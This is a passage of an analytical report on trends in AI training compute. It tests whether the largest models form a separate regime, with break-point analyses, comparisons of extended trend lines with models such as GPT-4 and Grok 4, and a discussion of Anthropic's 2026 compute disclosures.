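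| To count, a model needs | Bar before Master (FLOP) | Bar after Master (FLOP) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Z-score of 0.76 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 times |
| A new record | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²³ | 23 times |
| 10% of the previous record | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²² | 23 times |
| A place in the top ten | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.9 times |
| 10²³ FLOP | 10²³ | 10²³ | none |

Both definitions based on the record are sensitive to a single giant run. After Master, a model could use twice as much compute as the previous record holder, Google's translation system, and still miss the 10% bar. A top-ten definition is less sensitive because a giant run takes up only one place.

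The Z-score withstands a single giant model about as well as the top ten does, but unlike the other four bars, it is also sensitive to small models. Adding obscure, low-budget projects to the database shifts the average and the spread, which can change which models count as large.

A fixed threshold is the steadiest of the five definitions but the least useful for dating an era. In Epoch AI's current table, one model from 2019 used more than 10²³ FLOP, followed by two in 2020, eight in 2021, 21 in 2022 and 28 in 2023. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that more new models will cross the higher thresholds that regulators use each year than the year before, but that the number within a factor of ten of the largest run will stay at about 14 to 16 a year. The apparent start of an era also depends on which round number someone picks as the threshold. The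 first model above 10²⁰ FLOP appeared in December 2014, the first above 10²¹ in January 2016 and the first above 10²² in September 2019.

### The record jump of 2015

Sevilla and colleagues found the clearest break outside the Z-score rule when they defined the largest models as those that set compute records. Training compute for these models jumped about 300-fold around September 2015, even with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero excluded.

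The jump nearly disappears in Epoch AI's current table, which lists AlphaGo Fan at 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP and SNM-skip, a Google language model from December 2014, at 3.0 × 10²⁰. The record had risen about 90-fold in the six months before that, so if there was a sudden jump, it came in 2014. This depends heavily on the estimate for SNM-skip. If we leave that model out, AlphaGo Fan used about seven times as much compute as the previous record holder, a Google language model from September 2014. That is equivalent to a doubling every four and a half months, which is still ordinary growth for the period.

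The same table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, each less than 1/400 of the estimate that earlier studies used. Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference beside the figures, but the figure for Zero almost exactly matches the compute needed to learn from its games. The new estimates therefore probably leave out the compute used to play those games.

With those lower figures, neither program sets a record, but the record still grows slowly at first, from 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in September 2016 to 2.2 × 10²² three years later. It then grows 14-fold in the eight months to GPT-3. So AlphaGo was not the only reason growth looked slow after 2017, unless the estimate for Google's 2016 translation system, which is partly a guess, is much too high.

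### Lohn's bent line

In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) looked at models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. This keeps more data than a list of records while still excluding ordinary models. Lohn compared two fits to Epoch AI's database as of November 2023, a straight line on a logarithmic plot and a line that bends once, and found that the bent line fitted far better. It showed growth slowing, which Epoch AI reads the analysis as placing after about 2017.

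Lohn measured the improvement with the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC). A line with a bend will always fit at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters to adjust, so the score charges for each of them:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *n* is the number of models in the data and *L* is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data would be if the fitted line were right. Lower scores are better, but only the difference between two scores from the same data is meaningful. On the scale Lohn uses, a difference below 2 is insignificant, 2 to 5 is weak evidence and 5 to 10 is strong. The difference in favour of the bend was 32.

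If a bend and a straight line seemed equally likely beforehand, a difference of 32 corresponds to odds of about nine million to one. These odds only compare the two shapes, and both could be wrong. The calculation also assumes that models scatter around the line independently and in a bell curve. A 10% rule violates that assumption because it excludes every model below a tenth of the record. The direction of Lohn's result is therefore more trustworthy than the odds.

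### Epoch AI's break tests

In 2024, Epoch AI compared a single trend with one that changes slope and one that jumps. It did this for all notable models and for only those that were among the ten largest when released.

For all 333 notable models since 2010, no break was robustly better than steady growth of 4.1 times a year. The result was close, though: the bend scored only 6.2 points worse than steady growth, when the penalty for each extra parameter is 5.8 points with 333 models. The bend scored better in 42% of resampled datasets. Where it did appear, it was a speed-up, with a best date of December 2018 and a 90% interval from November 2013 to October 2023. The interval for growth after the bend ran from 3.9 to more than 100,000 times a year, presumably because some resamples put the bend so late that only about ten models remained to estimate the slope.

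The top ten gave a much clearer answer:

| Models | Trend | BIC | Cross-validation error | Best date for the break (interval) | Latest growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten | Single | 239.3 | 0.74 | none | 5.3 times |
| Top ten | Bend | 201.4 | 0.63 | Jan 2018 (Dec 2016–Jan 2018) | 3.3 times |
| Top ten | Jump | 195.1 | 0.60 | Jun 2018 (Dec 2016–Apr 2019) | 4.4 times |
| Without Master and Zero | Single | 222.4 | 0.53 | none | 5.3 times |
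| Without Master and Zero | Bend | 201.5 | 0.51 | Jan 2018 (Oct 2016–Aug 2019) | 4.2 times |
| Without Master and Zero | Jump | 203.2 | 0.54 | Aug 2018 (Sep 2014–Jun 2020) | 4.8 times |

Epoch AI preferred the bend without the two AlphaGo programs. It calls the interval for the bend's date an 80% interval in the text and a 90% interval in the appendix.

Leaving out two models cuts the BIC lead for a break from 44 points to 21. That lead is still large, and a trend with a break outperformed one without in every resampled dataset. But cross-validation hardly favours the bend. Adding the bend lowers the error from 0.53 to 0.51, a change far smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

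Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with every cutoff from the top five to the top twenty. Overall growth stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year, and a trend with a jump beat a single trend every time. Judging by the figures, this check probably included Master and Zero, so it doesn't show that the weaker result without them is equally stable.

On the same database, the old Z-score rule gives growth of only 3.7x a year, compared with 5.3x for the top ten. This is partly because the Z-score threshold moves with the average model, so the models above it tend to grow at about the average rate, regardless of how fast the very largest models grow.

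### A top ten that gets harder to enter

Membership of a running top ten means less when there are few models to compete with. In Epoch AI's current table, which starts in 2010, every one of the first 21 models ranks in the top ten at its release. The first to miss out dates from October 2013. After that, the definition becomes much more selective:

| Published | Models in the table | In the top ten at release | Share |
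|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | 18 | 18 | 100% |
| 2013–2015 | 35 | 19 | 54% |
| 2016–2018 | 59 | 14 | 24% |
| 2019–2020 | 70 | 19 | 27% |

The top ten models make up the whole sample in 2011 but only about its top quarter in 2017. This change alone would make the top ten appear to grow faster than other models until about 2017 and then slow to the same pace.

The effect could be large. If log compute follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.35 OOMs, as the 2022 study's fits imply, the average member of the top quarter is about 1.7 OOMs above the sample average. Gaining that much over six years adds nearly 0.3 OOMs a year, which almost doubles the annual growth factor. If training compute grew steadily by 4.1 times a year across all models, compute for the top ten would seem to grow by about eight times a year at first and about four times later.

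Epoch AI's results look much like this. Up to June 2020, compute for the top ten grew by a factor of 6.9 a year, against 3.2 for all notable models. After 2018, growth for the top ten slowed to 4.2. The calculation is rough, and the database has changed since 2024, so it doesn't prove that the slowdown was an illusion. But the check with other cutoffs can't rule out that possibility, because a top five or a top twenty also includes nearly every model at first.

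### A separate trend for each field

The 2022 study also split its models by field, which gives another way to explain a high group without a new regime:

| Field | Models | Start and end of line (FLOP) | Doubling time in months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6 × 10¹⁴ to 6 × 10²¹ | 6.0 (5.1–7.4) |
| Language | 36 | 1 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10²³ | 4.8 (4.1–6.2) |
| Games | 13 | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10²³ | 4.5 (no usable interval) |
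| Other | 19 | 1 × 10¹⁶ to 7 × 10²¹ | 6.8 (5.8–8.2) |

Training compute followed one fairly steady trend in vision and another in language. It showed no clear trend in games, where the data fit anything from no growth to more than tenfold growth a year. Sevilla and colleagues suggested that there were too few game-playing systems to reveal a trend, that different games might need very different amounts of compute, or that researchers had not pursued progress in games as systematically as elsewhere.

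Many of the first large-scale models played games, and most of the later ones were language models. A single line through all of them joins two fields at different stages, so its slope may not describe either. At the end of the data in early 2022, the language line was about 33 times higher than the vision line, and the large-scale line was about 30 times higher than the regular-scale line. Sorting the models by field therefore gives nearly the same gap at that date as sorting them by size. But when the lines are traced back to the start of 2016, the language line is only about four times higher than the vision line, far too little to account for a thousandfold gap.

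Epoch AI finds that the largest vision and language models used similar amounts of compute before 2020, after which language models pulled ahead and vision-only models never caught up. In its 2024 analysis, the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017. Growth among the ten largest slowed to about 5-fold a year around June 2020 (90% interval April 2019 to December 2021), once these models had reached the frontier of AI as a whole.

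This casts doubt on one of Lohn's signs of slowing growth. The gaps between OpenAI's first four GPT models lengthened from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. By Epoch AI's estimates, compute rose roughly 100-fold, 160-fold and 70-fold across those gaps, so growth per year fell steeply. But GPT-1 used about 1/480 as much compute as the largest model of its day. OpenAI could scale up so quickly at first because it was starting far behind.

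### What a bend can and cannot show

A break in a single trend line is a change over time, whereas the large-scale hypothesis is about two groups of models existing at once. Suppose a tenth of all models had always used a thousand times more compute than the rest, and both groups grew at the same rate. A single line through all the models would show no break, despite the two obvious groups. If every developer's compute growth had instead slowed in 2018, the line would bend even with only one group.

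The top ten comes closest to testing the date directly. If a new class of much larger models had arrived in late 2015, it would have filled the top ten within a year or so and raised the trend line. Instead, Epoch AI's best-fitting break dates are all in 2018. However, its tests allow only one break, so a stronger one in 2018 could hide an earlier jump.

For each year from 2017 to 2023, Kumar and Manning measured how much of the total training compute went to models below a given size. On logarithmic axes, the relationship was close to a straight line. Models ten times larger received about 8 to 13 times as much compute in total, so each tenfold range of size contained about the same number of models. An empty band between ordinary and large-scale models would have appeared as a flat stretch, but a thinly filled band might not have, because the largest models dominate the totals.

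They also found it unclear which standard distribution, if any, fits training compute. This makes every calculation that assumes a bell curve less reliable, including the one above for the top ten.

### Back to one growth rate

In 2024, Epoch AI replaced the Z-score rule with a top-ten rule, which was simpler, less sensitive to outliers and low-compute models, and closer to its researchers' intuitive idea of a frontier model. It has since narrowed the definition to the top five. It summarised the 2024 results as training compute growing four to five times a year, because notable models, frontier models and the leading companies' top models all grew at about that rate.

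The latest version of the analysis still fits one line to notable models. It covers 428 models and gives growth of 4.7 times a year in the results table, though its headline gives 4.4. For the largest models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a single rate of five times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. That rate covers only frontier language models, and because it starts in 2020, it leaves out AlphaGo, the 2018 slowdown and most of the years when language models were catching up.

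## Do the largest training runs still stand apart?

If a second regime of AI training began in late 2015 and lasted, its models should still use far more compute than ordinary ones, and that compute should still grow at a different rate. Developers have released nearly five years of new models since the 2022 study's data ended, so we can extend its two trend lines and compare them with those models.

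### Extending the 2022 lines

If regular-scale compute kept doubling every 5.9 months and large-scale compute every 10.7, the two trend lines would meet around the middle of 2027, at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Google's Gemini Ultra passed that level in December 2023. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that Gemini Ultra used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used 2 × 10²⁵.

The large-scale trend line ended at 6 × 10²³ FLOP in February 2022. Extending it gives about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for March 2023 and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for December 2023. Training GPT-4 took 14 times as much compute as the extended line gives for its date, and training Gemini Ultra took 20 times as much.

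Comparing GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra with the line is unfair because the line describes the average of a group, and they were the largest known models of their time. The 2022 study's large-scale models scatter around their line by about 0.45 OOMs. In a bell-shaped group of 19 models with that scatter, the largest would typically be about seven times the line's value. After this correction, GPT-4 is only twice as large as expected and Gemini Ultra three times.

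But without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the scatter around the trend line is only about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so the largest model would typically be three or four times above the line. By that standard, GPT-4 is about four times too large and Gemini Ultra about six times.

We can avoid the problem by starting from the largest model of 2020 instead of a group average. Epoch AI did this with GPT-3, using growth rates of four and five times a year. We added the first row below, which uses the growth rate of the large-scale line.

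| Growth from GPT-3 (May 2020) | March 2023 (FLOP) | December 2023 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times a year (doubling every 10.7 months) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 times a year | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 times a year | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Estimate for the actual model | 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 5 × 10²⁵ (Gemini Ultra) |

The faster rates project training compute to within a factor of two for both models, while the large-scale rate's projections are too low by a factor of seven for GPT-4 and ten for Gemini Ultra. Even with a doubling time of 7.9 months, the fastest within the 2022 study's 95% interval, the projection for GPT-4 would be too low by a factor of more than three.

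The success of the faster rates counts for less because Epoch AI calculated them from data that included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Using only models published before GPT-3, it would have projected growth of three to seven times a year, which gives about 7 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023. That range contains GPT-4 but spans a factor of ten, and a forecaster in 2020 could not have been much more precise.

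### A steady distance above the ordinary trend

The largest training run that outsiders know of is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. We can compare it and earlier record-setting models with both 2022 lines:

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of large-scale line | Multiple of regular-scale line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
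| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 3 × 10²³ | 15 | 6,800 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 2 | 190 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 14 | 220 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 20 | 190 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 200 |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the largest models stayed at about 200 times the compute of the regular-scale trend line. Their compute doubled about every 5.8 months, almost exactly the rate that Sevilla and colleagues found for ordinary models. Most of the narrowing they saw had happened by 2020, when the Go programs' extremely large training runs stopped affecting the comparison.

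The gap in training compute between the largest models and the rest has held steady, but compute for the largest models no longer grows at a separate rate. A single population would also show a steady gap if compute for every kind of model grew at the same rate.

The figure of 200 is rough because it relies on extending a trend line beyond February 2022. Epoch AI found that notable models' compute grew 4.4-fold a year from then until May 2024, but the 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 11.8. The figure also depends on which line is used. The 2022 study's line for all models rises more slowly than its regular-scale line, and against it the multiple increases from about 55 for GPT-3 to 140 for Grok 4. Neither comparison shows the largest models merging with the rest.

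Estimates of Grok 4's training compute also vary. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that some people put xAI's largest run at 10²⁷ FLOP and others closer to 10²⁶. Across that range, Grok 4 would be 40 to 400 times above the regular-scale line.

### How language models made large runs ordinary

Language models reached the frontier of training compute around mid-2020. After that, each larger language model also had to be one of the largest models of any kind.

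The slowdown appears only among the largest models. For the ten largest language models at any time, Epoch AI found that a trend with a bend in June 2020 fitted better than a steady one in 98% of resampled datasets. The trend with a bend also predicted held-out models slightly better. Epoch AI thought growth after the bend could have been as high as sevenfold a year rather than fivefold.

If training compute grew fivefold a year for the largest language models and 9.5-fold a year for notable language models overall from mid-2020 to May 2024, the gap between the typical notable model and the largest shrank by a factor of about twelve. Some of this narrowing may come from how Epoch AI chose models, since an expensive training run can now qualify a model as notable. But the number of large runs also rose sharply. Epoch AI's table has only one model from 2019 above 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How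 many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably passed that level by May 2025, and fewer than half of them were notable.

A run a third the size of GPT-3's had thus gone from rare to routine in about six years. This growth was concentrated in language modeling, because developers now needed a large run to build a competitive general-purpose language model, while researchers working on narrower problems often did not. In that sense language models do form a high-compute group, but they entered it gradually, most of them years after AlphaGo.

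### The crowd below the record

Large models would also stand apart if few models used just slightly less compute. Epoch AI measured each notable model's compute as a fraction of the largest run. The distribution was heavy-tailed, with a few models near the top and many far below, and its shape had stayed fairly consistent since 2010. A new class of giant models from 2015 onward should have changed that shape by adding a cluster near the top.

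More models now come close to the largest training run. In a typical year since 2010, three notable models used more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. The trend is weak, but the number of such models has grown by about 11% a year, and faster from 2019 to 2024. If it kept growing at 11%, there would be 11 in 2030, somewhat fewer than the 14 to 16 a year that Kumar and Manning forecast. The total number of notable models has grown faster, by about 20% a year, so a smaller share of them are near the record.

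Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI projected that ten notable models would have passed that level by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 for the later date. Since 10²⁶ FLOP is five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, even the lowest projection would put ten models well above GPT-4's scale.

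Those projections count a base model and its later versions as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built from it, DeepSeek-R1, share an entry. They also leave out models without a public compute estimate, and only 44 of 70 notable base models from 2023 had such an estimate. The missing models could fill the gap below the record or widen it, and the published data don't show which.

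### Why nobody is known to have passed Grok 4

In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. If the largest run had grown fourfold a year since GPT-3, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, five times Grok 4's compute. Fivefold annual growth would have brought it to about 10²⁸ FLOP, about twenty times Grok 4's. So either the largest runs have fallen behind the trend, or developers have trained larger models without disclosing the compute they used.

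There are good reasons for a real delay. If GPT-5 had continued the roughly hundredfold jumps between earlier GPT models, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) in 2025. OpenAI instead used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its previous model, GPT-4.5, according to Transformer. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025 and that a 10²⁷ FLOP run would take at least 200,000. A run that size would have occupied close to half of the company's chips for about three months, when it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

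By You's calculation, continuing the old pattern of a model a hundred times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considered unrealistic. A hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, since capacity would need to grow only about fivefold each year. According to You's forecast, no new 10²⁷ FLOP pretraining run would happen until 2027.

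Training time may also limit growth in compute. Epoch AI divided the growth in compute for the ten largest models since 2018, about 4.2-fold a year, into three parts. The number of chips grew 1.7-fold a year, training time 1.5-fold and chip speed 1.4-fold. Developers can keep buying more and faster chips, but they cannot lengthen training runs by half every year for long. After five such increases, a 60-day run would last more than a year, and competitors would have released newer models before it finished. If training time stopped rising and the other two factors continued, compute would grow only about 2.4-fold a year. That is close to the large-scale trend of the 2022 study, but the limit on training time applies to any developer near the frontier.

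OpenAI could also improve its models with reinforcement learning after pretraining, which for a time brought similar gains to a larger pretraining run at a small fraction of the cost. Transformer notes that this later stage has since become expensive too, which may make larger pretraining runs attractive again.

### Anthropic's smaller runs

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some with far less. The models below that level included some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement. McCandlish said that people outside the company generally overestimated how much compute it used, and he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

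Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used at least five times as much compute as most of these models, although it came out months before any of them. The totals also appear comparable in scope. Anthropic's figure includes training after pretraining, according to a clarification noted in a LessWrong forum discussion (backslashN 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

The word "most" allows exceptions. In the same discussion, the forum user Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and thought Opus 5.5 probably had too. Nesov guessed that the first version of Fable 5 used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, not far below Grok 4. But Nesov had guessed the same figure for earlier Opus models, and after the announcement thought it might be about four times too high. An outside estimate for Grok 4 could be wrong by a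 similar factor.

Anthropic's figure is more reliable than these guesses, and it fits an earlier statement by the company. In March 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). More than a year later, most of its new models were still below 10²⁶ FLOP.

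Under the 2022 sorting rule, many of these models might not count as large-scale. If we extend the study's trend for all notable models, the average reaches about 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2026. The rule's cutoff, a Z-score of 0.76, corresponds to roughly ten times that average, or 10²⁶ FLOP. This estimate could be off by a factor of several, but it shows how a company could release some of the world's leading models without any of them clearly qualifying as large-scale.

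The largest runs can no longer be treated as the leading developers' flagship projects without checking each model, though that was reasonable in the first years of the supposed era. Transformer reports that reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, despite its larger pretraining run. Andrew Lohn, whose analysis found the bend in the trend for near-record models, told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result". If that is right, Grok 4 leads in compute because xAI was making up for weaker algorithms. Like AlphaGo Zero, it could hold the record for a long time because competitors had better uses for their chips.

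Companies may instead use efficient methods to get more from smaller runs for a while, then apply the same methods to much larger ones, which would fit the hypothesis better. Nesov expects Anthropic's next major pretraining run, which the company delayed to January 2027, to use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of that size would restore some of the lost growth, but several developers would have to do the same before the largest runs looked like a separate trend.

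### Compute outside the final run

Cottier and colleagues estimated that total development compute was no more than about four times that of the final training run. While the ratio was that low, it was reasonable to compare projects by their final runs alone.

At Anthropic the ratio now seems to be much higher. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with more than half going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. If an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million. Half of Anthropic's compute spending in those six months would cover more than 30 such runs, so the final runs of released models probably account for only a small part of its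 research spending. The rest could include experiments, failed runs and unreleased models.

Spending can also grow quickly while the size of training runs does not. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A company with a very large budget can now spend it on thousands of smaller experiments instead of a few flagship models. In a database of final runs, that company would look much like one with far less money.

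Unreleased models create a further gap in the data. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) charts Anthropic's pretraining loss over time. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before later training, and lower is better. The charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026 (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on a combined measure of abilities. OpenAI's chart, published two weeks earlier, also includes an unreleased model from November.

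We can't tell from either chart how much compute these models used. A developer can lower the loss with a bigger run, but also with better data or algorithms. The unreleased models could have used several times as much compute as Grok 4, or less.

Some models may no longer have a single final training run. Nesov suspects that both companies continue pretraining the same model and release improved versions along the way. If so, counting each version's training compute from the beginning would include the same early training several times, while counting only the additional compute would make a very large model look small.

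Better reporting would solve part of this problem. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they allocate compute. The most useful figures for testing the large-scale hypothesis would be the compute used for each run, including unreleased ones, and the total compute used for experiments. Researchers would need these figures from several companies, since a gap between Anthropic's runs would be weak evidence about the field.
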